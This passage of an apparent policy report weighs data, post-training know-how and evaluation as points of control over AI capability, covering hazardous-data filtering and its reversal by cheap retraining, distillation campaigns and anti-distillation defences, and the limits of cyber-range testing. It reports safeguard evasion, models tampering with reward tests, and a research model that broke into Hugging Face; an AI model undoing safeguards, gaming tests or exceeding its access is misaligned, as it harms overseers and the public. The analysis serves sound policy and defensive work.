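The owner of a private collection can refuse to share it. The largest such collections belong to social networks and messaging services, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that each group holds about a quadrillion tokens. But using all of these tokens would postpone the data shortage by only about a year and a half. The text is probably worse than ordinary web text, training on it would violate users' privacy, and the owners compete with each other. A company could gain an advantage from its own users' messages, but a government that restricted such data would take little away from a rival state with large platforms of its own.

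Scientific collections are harder to replace. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a report by the American National Academies, well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures. Controlling access to such collections need not stop research. The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from 500,000 people under one set of access rules, and EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, credits it with more than 18,000 peer-reviewed publications.

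Some American legislators want to treat such data as a national resource. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would create a single secured entry point to federal biological data. A national laboratory would run a pilot within two years and the full system within five, so if Congress passed the bill in 2027, the full system would arrive around 2032. The bill's sponsor, Todd Young, says it would also keep the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting the data. The system might help the United States lead in biological AI, but it would do little to slow a rival's development of general-purpose models.

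### Expert-made material and simulated tasks

Developers also pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write example answers, grade responses and design tasks. Many of these tasks are reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with an automatic check. For example, a model might receive a faulty program and make many attempts to repair it. Hidden tests score each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed.

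Selling high-quality data has become a large business. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, one of the main sellers, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and thinks Scale AI was probably about as large. The main customers are the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend on the order of billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments.

Customers pay for quality rather than quantity, since nobody could buy enough human writing to replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, a few times as many as the best public datasets contain, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

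A government could fairly easily require the largest sellers of high-quality data to verify their customers, report big contracts and refuse buyers from restricted countries. But these rules would be easy to get around, because the main inputs are experts' time and ordinary software. If an hour of expert time costs $100, $1 billion buys 10 million hours, or about 5,000 people working full-time for a year. A large Chinese company could hire that many specialists at home. Developers can also write tasks themselves, and they increasingly use models to help.

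Rules for sellers make more sense in a few dangerous subjects. Governments could require a licence to sell training tasks in virology, for instance, where fewer people are qualified to write them and an unusual order would stand out. Such a rule would not restrict the material that scientists have already published.

### Removing dangerous material before training

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that most frontier laboratories already do some basic filtering to keep dangerous material out of training. The laboratories give few details, so outsiders can't tell how much they remove or how well the filtering works.

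In the best-known public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words, or 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents. On the harder of two knowledge tests, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

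The team then tried to undo the filtering by retraining the models on the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is still less than a thousandth of what the models originally trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for an attacker who has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model.

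Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins reduced the performance of larger models more, but retraining restored the lost performance for less than $80 of chip time, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters). Restoring that model took three to six times as much compute as restoring one about a fifth of its size. Nobody has tested whether the cost keeps rising in proportion to size, but if it does, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000, which might deter an individual but not a state.

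Developers may be able to make retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much retraining data as it did with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, a $100 attack would cost over $2,000.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of defences the team tried withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. The team points out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need much help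 from the model. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for.

A filter strict enough to catch the dangerous text also removes useful science. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to a few of the model's parameters, which the developer can delete before release. In its tests, this removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did for the same drop in performance on other subjects.

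### Graded access to dangerous biological data

Retraining is cheap only for someone who has the data, so some researchers want to restrict the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels:

| Level | What it covers, in broad terms | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
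| 2 | How certain viruses spread among animals and cross between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses affect people | Approval of the specific use |
| 4 | Altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs on a secured computer system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Several health databases already work this way, though not for large AI training runs. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover only newly created data and would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

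One objection, which *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines, is that the controls could delay the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any disease causing a significant outbreak. The hardest period would be the first few weeks, when scientists need to share data but officials may not yet have recognised the outbreak.

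The levels also assume that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect because genetic sequences alone reveal too little. This assumption may be wrong, since some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. But Maiwald and colleagues found encouraging evidence for controls, because their models needed data on a particular family of viruses and did not pick up the skill from other families.

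More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of data controls, but no government appears to have adopted the five levels. American rules on dangerous pathogens cover physical samples, not genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases. A draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, covers laboratory work with disease agents, modified organisms and toxins, but doesn't list datasets.

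For now, developers decide for themselves which data to leave out of training. Some leave out virus data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes graded access to the finished tools as well. Restricting access to either the data or the tools would require identifying determined impostors. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls".

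### Two effects of rising efficiency

Better data reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, so open datasets also weaken controls on chips. A developer that keeps its best data private slows this effect.

Better methods also let models learn from fewer examples, so a smaller leak becomes enough. Suppose a small actor can get 1 percent of a guarded collection, and the amount of data needed for a given skill falls each year by a factor d. The control fails after

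years = ln 100 / ln d

This is 11.4 years if d is 1.5, 6.6 years if d is 2, and 4.2 years if d is 3. Nobody has measured d for dangerous biological data. A smaller collection is easier to keep in one secure place but also easier to steal, and scientists may publish enough similar results that an attacker wouldn't need it.

### Estimates for the two aims

| Kind of data | Holding a lead | Denying a fixed capability |
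|---|---|---|
| Public text | No control now | No control now |
| Private text | Slight help until about 2030 | No control now |
| Expert-made material | Slight help until about 2029 | Little control, except perhaps in dangerous subjects |
| Hazardous data, already public | No control now | Only a brief obstacle for unskilled users |
| Hazardous data, unpublished | Little help | Until about 2034, if rules begin in 2028 |

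The date for private text is the median forecast of 2028 plus the extra year and a half of supply. The date for expert-made material is a guess at when models will write and check most training tasks, with a plausible range of 2027 to 2032. The 2034 date assumes that the data needed for a given skill halves each year. Values of d from 3 down to 1.5 would give dates from 2032 to 2039. The 2034 date applies only to actors without advanced laboratories, because a state could repeat the experiments, and only if other countries with major laboratories adopt similar rules.

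The most useful experiment would retrain a filtered model each year on smaller and smaller samples of the withheld data, to measure how quickly the amount needed falls. If models trained only on public sequences came to match those trained on laboratory measurements, guarding the measurements would achieve little. The clearest sign that guarding expert-made material achieves little would be a Chinese developer matching American models on unfamiliar tasks, using only training tasks made in China. If neither Congress nor NIH extends biosafety rules to datasets by the end of 2028, more of the new data will become public and the 2034 date will no longer hold.

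## Whether post-training know-how can be kept from spreading

Developers can't keep the basic methods of post-training secret, because researchers have already published most of them. They can more easily protect training tasks, the hidden reasoning of the best models and the experience of their staff. Know-how leaks mainly through distillation, which lets a rival learn from a model's answers without knowing how its developer made it. Better safeguards against distillation may add about three months to the American lead over China until around 2029, but they do little to keep a given level of capability from small groups.

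### The three steps of post-training

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model on example questions with good answers, which raises the probability it gives to each word of those answers.

In the second step, the model learns from preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores are set so that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

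1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the chance is 88 percent. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

The third step is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Suppose a model tries a programming task 16 times and four attempts pass. In GRPO, a method that DeepSeek published in 2024, each attempt gets the score

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

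With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the four successes score +1.7 and the failures −0.6. These scores set how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing. A model therefore has to be fairly good at a task before reinforcement learning can improve it, and fine-tuning on good examples gets it to that point.

### Published methods, trade secrets and experience

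| Part of post-training | Where the knowledge is |
|---|---|
| Training algorithms | Published papers |
| Complete recipes for smaller models | Published, for example with the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models |
| Training tasks, graders and data mixtures of leading models | Trade secrets |
| Full reasoning of leading closed models | Trade secret, though rivals have extracted some of it |
| Knowing which experiments to trust and when a training run is going wrong | Staff experience |

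Experience matters because reinforcement learning fails in ways that the formulas don't predict. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them, and an engineer who has seen this before knows what to look for. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None had succeeded from written instructions without contact with people who had already built one. AI methods are probably easier to copy than lasers, since code can be reproduced exactly and engineers can quickly test whether the copy works.

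Know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves can't legally take documents, but keeps the judgement learned on the job. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn enough from leaked knowledge to skip the experiments.

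Theft is rarer, or at least less visible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Someone who stole a model's weights would still have to learn how to build the next model.

### How distillation works

To distil a skill, a developer collects problems that require it, records answers from a stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad ones and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. The teacher can also clean other training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

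Distillation saves so much compute because the student doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. If a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a success. If training on the teacher's examples raises the student's success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81 percent, and reinforcement learning can then improve the student further.

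When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One version, trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, scored 47 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Another, fine-tuned on R1's answers, scored 72.6 percent.

Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so one pass through that data costs

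6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. However, the student had already been pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Distillation adds skills to a good base model with little compute but doesn't supply the base model, which is one reason chip controls still restrict companies that distil.

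Small students also lose more of what the teacher can do. Epoch AI lists the results for several students of R1, where GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
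| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models may also do worse outside the subjects their developers chose, especially on questions that require recalling facts. The student model can't learn what the teacher's outputs don't reveal, including the design of the teacher's network and any abilities its developer withholds.

### The accusations of 2026

Distillation is common and often legal. Many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated unauthorised distillation as a breach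 of contract.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes allegations that DeepSeek had run campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024 and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

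Later that month, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed people connected to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents in November and found independent evidence that the practice is widespread, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encouraged distillation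 but didn't tell companies to use American models.

These documents show how far distillation has spread, but they give little evidence of how much it improved China's best models. Many of the published projects were small and used teacher models that are now old, and companies have little reason to publish anything that breaches a contract.

The first sign that safeguards slow Chinese developers down came on 26 November, when The Business Times reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source partly blamed better protection against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could delay it into 2027. This evidence is weak because it rests on one person's account and developers often miss release dates for ordinary reasons.

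### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

Chinese laboratories have invented efficient methods of their own. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, describes their work on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token, or piece of text, to the others. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons. If the model compares each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, it needs about 200 million comparisons, plus the computation to select those tokens. One analyst credits Chinese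 laboratories with cutting the computation for attention about tenfold.

A developer can't get a method like this by collecting a rival's answers, because the answers don't reveal how the model produced them. Z.AI also says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released days before the report of its delay, match models about three times as large. But such methods mainly make a model cheaper to train and run. They don't improve its ability to repair software or plan a long task, the skills for which a strong teacher model helps most. So both explanations can be true, and DeepSeek's low training cost fits either. The American agencies object that the $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

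The amount of data suggests that distillation helps a lot. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, while R1's whole fine-tuning dataset had about 6.4 billion. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the exchanges would cost $2 million to $6 million, far less than the leading American companies spend on training data. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep paying for something that didn't work.

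Two rough estimates of the size of the benefit agree. One is Epoch AI's several-fold saving in compute for broad abilities. The other comes from the figures that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave for the American lead with and without distillation, which differ by six to nine months. If the compute needed for a capability otherwise falls threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, a rival's position improves by a factor of 12 a year. Distillation would then be worth

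12^(6/12) ≈ 3.5-fold to 12^(9/12) ≈ 6.4-fold

in compute. The agreement is reassuring, though Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy and Anthropic has an interest in a high number.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves differ partly because people measure different things. When Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models, distillation cut the compute needed several-fold for GPQA but more than a hundredfold for a mathematics test. The definition of distillation is also unclear. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to train a small model that converts PDFs to text, uses that model to prepare a large dataset, and trains a new model on the result. It is hard to say whether the final model is distilled from GPT.

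According to CNAS, nobody has measured the effect directly because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the model nor the data. Comparing test scores doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that Chinese developers copied those skills from American models or that they gave them priority.

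### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Cost to customers | Cost to open science |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Harder to see why an agent went wrong | Outsiders can't study how the model reasons |
| Checking who customers are | Delays, less privacy, accounts closed by mistake | Some students and foreign researchers lose access |
| Limiting bulk use | Large automated jobs become slower | Researchers can't build large public datasets |
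| Altering answers for suspected copiers | Some honest users get worse answers | Experiments on the model become unreliable |
| Secrecy about methods | Harder to judge a product before buying it | Others can't check or build on the results |
| Security against theft | Possibly higher prices | Less exchange with universities |

Hiding a model's reasoning has the best evidence behind it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises tests in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security. Students that saw a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. In another internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders may still find methods that OpenAI didn't test, and rivals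 can still train on the final answers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

Customer checks are difficult because no single company sees all the traffic. Cloud providers such as Amazon sell access to other companies' models and promise not to show those companies what customers write. CNAS wants the government to clarify that competitors may share warning signs without breaking antitrust or privacy law. Checks can also shut out many customers by mistake. Seth quotes Chhabra as saying that Anthropic closes millions of accounts a week for helping distillation. If it were wrong about 1 percent of a million accounts, 10,000 honest customers would lose access every week.

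Limits on bulk use have a similar problem. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A limit strict enough to stop copying would also block many of the customers who pay most.

Developers can also change the answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing a teacher's words so that its answers stay useful to readers but make poor training data. In one test the teacher's accuracy stayed at 80 percent, while the student's fell from 62 to about 45 percent. Zico Kolter, who presented the work, expects that copiers could get around it. Some of the altered answers contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The American agencies recommend subtly altering answers for suspected copiers without telling them, so a customer wrongly suspected would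 never find out.

Secrecy and legal pressure could hurt open research more than they hurt China. Lambert says the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. If American law made such models risky to use, he thinks replacing them would take at least six months, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed products. He favors punishing fraud and hacking, but not ordinary distillation.

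### Why a copier stays behind

A company that relies on distillation can't start until the leader releases a model, and then it has to collect the model's answers and train on them. Suppose the leader tests a finished model for two months before release, and the copier needs one month to collect data and three to train. The copier ends up six months behind, and by then the leader is working on something better. CNAS reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, so copiers lose little time at the start, but they still have to train. If the leader kept its best model private for another four months, the delay would grow from six months to ten, though the leader would lose four months of sales.

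The copier can catch up if it acquires as much compute as the leader and invents better methods, or if the leader stops improving at the tasks that matter. The most likely route is reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from checked results isn't limited to the level of the model it copied. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing against itself until it beat the best human players. A Chinese laboratory could do the same in programming or mathematics if it had enough compute and good tasks.

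Companies that distil other developers' models can also switch to different ones. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes how Moonshot switched after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. One developer's safeguards therefore achieve little if a comparable model remains easy to distil.

The investor Kevin Xu, whose argument Lambert relays, thinks the leading companies may benefit from being copied, because companies that depend on distillation never learn to lead. If so, cutting them off from distillation would help the United States for a while but create stronger competitors later. This may be true of the weakest companies, but it seems less likely for DeepSeek or Z.AI, which already develop their own methods and would gain from using distillation as well.

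### Estimates for the two aims

Protecting post-training know-how will probably add about three months to the United States' lead until around 2029, with a plausible range of one to six months. By Chhabra's figures, stopping all distillation would add six to nine months, but partial safeguards, alternative teachers and open-weight models will probably eliminate more than half of that gain. The 2029 date and its range of 2027 to 2032 are the same as for expert-made training material, because a laboratory whose models can write and check their own training tasks has less need of a stronger teacher.

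Controlling post-training methods that have already been published can no longer deny anyone a fixed capability. Safeguards on closed models still help, because it is hard to distill a dangerous skill from a model that refuses dangerous requests. They help only until an open-weight model has the same ability, since its developer can't close anyone's account. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as the UK AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will be available to copy from an open-weight model between April and July 2027.

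A smaller version of the experiment that CNAS describes would do most to narrow these estimates. A laboratory with open training data could train several versions of one base model, using a strong teacher model's full reasoning for one, summaries of that reasoning for another, only its final answers for a third, and no teacher for a fourth. Each version would then get the same reinforcement learning. If the gap between the versions closed as reinforcement learning continued, safeguards would delay the spread of know-how by less than three months.

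The next Chinese releases will also be informative, but the chip rule took effect at almost the same time as OpenAI's latest safeguards, so the effects of the two will be hard to separate. Z.AI has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad. If both fall further behind by the end of 2027, and Google and Meta have tightened their safeguards too, distillation probably mattered more than these estimates assume. If Z.AI keeps pace without distilling American models, the control may already have lost most of its value.

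## Whether evaluation can serve as a point of control

Evaluation is a weak chokepoint on its own, because developers can build or buy the tests they need. A law that forbids release until a model passes a test could be more effective, but only against developers that the government can already punish, for example by closing a market to them or cutting off their supply of chips. Until about 2029, such a law could probably delay the spread of each new dangerous capability by a few months.

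### What evaluators need and what they can compel

Evaluators need test questions, a secure place to run the model, specialists to judge the results, access to the model before release, and legal authority in case the developer refuses.

Question sets are the easiest to get, but they can't show how an AI agent would carry out a long attack. Evaluators therefore build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from public hacking puzzles to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and had little of the monitoring that real defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

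AI hasn't yet replaced the specialists who design evaluations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Developers control evaluators' access and can set conditions on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check those conclusions.

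Few evaluators have any legal authority:

| Body | Role | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models | Inspections, limits on market access, fines |
| AISI (Britain) | Tests models and builds ranges | Set up to work by agreement with developers |
| CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST | Tests American and foreign models | Set up to work by agreement with developers |
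| METR | Measures how well models do long tasks and AI research | Nothing |
| Irregular, SpecterOps and other private firms | Test models or build ranges | Nothing |

AISI and CAISI also test models from countries where they have no agreements. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They could warn the public about what they found, but they couldn't make Moonshot change the model.

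### Why withholding tests would slow few developers

Developers need tests to find out whether a change has improved a model, but a government would probably struggle to slow them by denying them good tests, because substitutes are easy to find. The security firm SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its cyber ranges, sells dozens of ready-made scenarios, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A government could bar it from selling to certain countries, but security engineers in those countries could build their own.

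Developers also produce tests as a by-product of training. A reinforcement-learning task with an automatic check is already a test, and developers need only text that a pre-trained model hasn't seen to judge it. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code for this, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI also ran its own safety evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which the model had to pass before staff could use it.

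Keeping tests of weapons knowledge secret may be worthwhile, because a good test reveals which steps are hard. Secrecy keeps some information from attackers but doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

### What a required test depends on

A developer has to take a legally required pre-release test seriously only if it would lose something by ignoring the law. The European Commission can threaten a company's sales in Europe, but this matters little to a laboratory that has none. A government could also cut off a developer's access to chips or cloud computing, but then enforcement of the test depends mainly on control over hardware.

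A rule about release also does not cover models that stay inside the company, such as the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. To include them, a law would have to require tests before internal use, and inspectors would need to know that the models exist.

Inspectors would also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the test and the deployed model in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then confirm that the weights match without being able to copy them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. Physical inspections could partly compensate for this weakness, but they too require control over the data centre.

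Evaluation also has a statistical problem, because a model passes a test for a dangerous ability by failing at the task, and a few failures prove little. If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, a test of ten attempts will miss the ability 90 percent of the time. An evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 percent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a 1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

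### How quickly models outgrow a test

AISI's cyber ranges show how little time a hard test can last:

| Range | What it simulates | First models to solve it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All 23 completed runs |

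AISI reported the first of these results in April 2026 and the last on 1 December. The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

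AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes into the network that nobody had planted. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Success on the test doesn't show whether a model barely succeeded or could do far more.

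The same thing has happened to simpler tests. The assessment of Kimi K3 in July used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on it, according to OpenAI.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

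To find out how long a task takes, evaluators have to pay people to do it. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours and costs about $1 million at $300 an hour. At the current pace, models will reach a horizon of about 270 hours within a year. Fifty tasks of that length would cost over $8 million, and each would take a specialist nearly seven weeks. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in autumn 2028. Models would then improve several times over before a person could finish a task that long.

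The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This would be a serious problem for a law that bans release above, say, 40 hours, because the error equals about four months of progress in either direction.

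Tasks that require judgement are harder still to score. When METR asked models to grade philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, but nobody has a set of correct answers for choosing a research direction or planning a campaign of attacks. Those abilities may matter more for catastrophic risk than any that a computer can check.

### The American dispute over licences and blocking

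Anthropic and some safety advocates disagree about how strong a testing law should be. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

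The argument for licensing evaluators is that a developer who chooses and pays its own has a reason to pick a lenient one. A government can set standards for licensed evaluators and remove those that pass everything. But licensing shrinks an already small pool of specialists, and a slow licensing office could hold up harmless models.

The choice of evaluator can matter even when everyone is honest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI later saw the same model break into its hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The findings may both be right because the targets differed, but a developer allowed to choose its evaluator would rather show a regulator Irregular's finding.

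AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within about a week. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have had only days to persuade a judge to block the model. It would also have needed to prove that harm was imminent, which a test without safeguards doesn't establish. OpenAI gave the model its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability and released it with safeguards.

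The opposite rule would require a developer to show that its model is safe before release, which would keep the model off the market while experts disagree. That would protect better against a rare catastrophe but delay models that defenders could use to find flaws. The government already has some power to act without either bill, since the Trump administration temporarily banned access to Mythos earlier in the year.

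### A limit on perplexity

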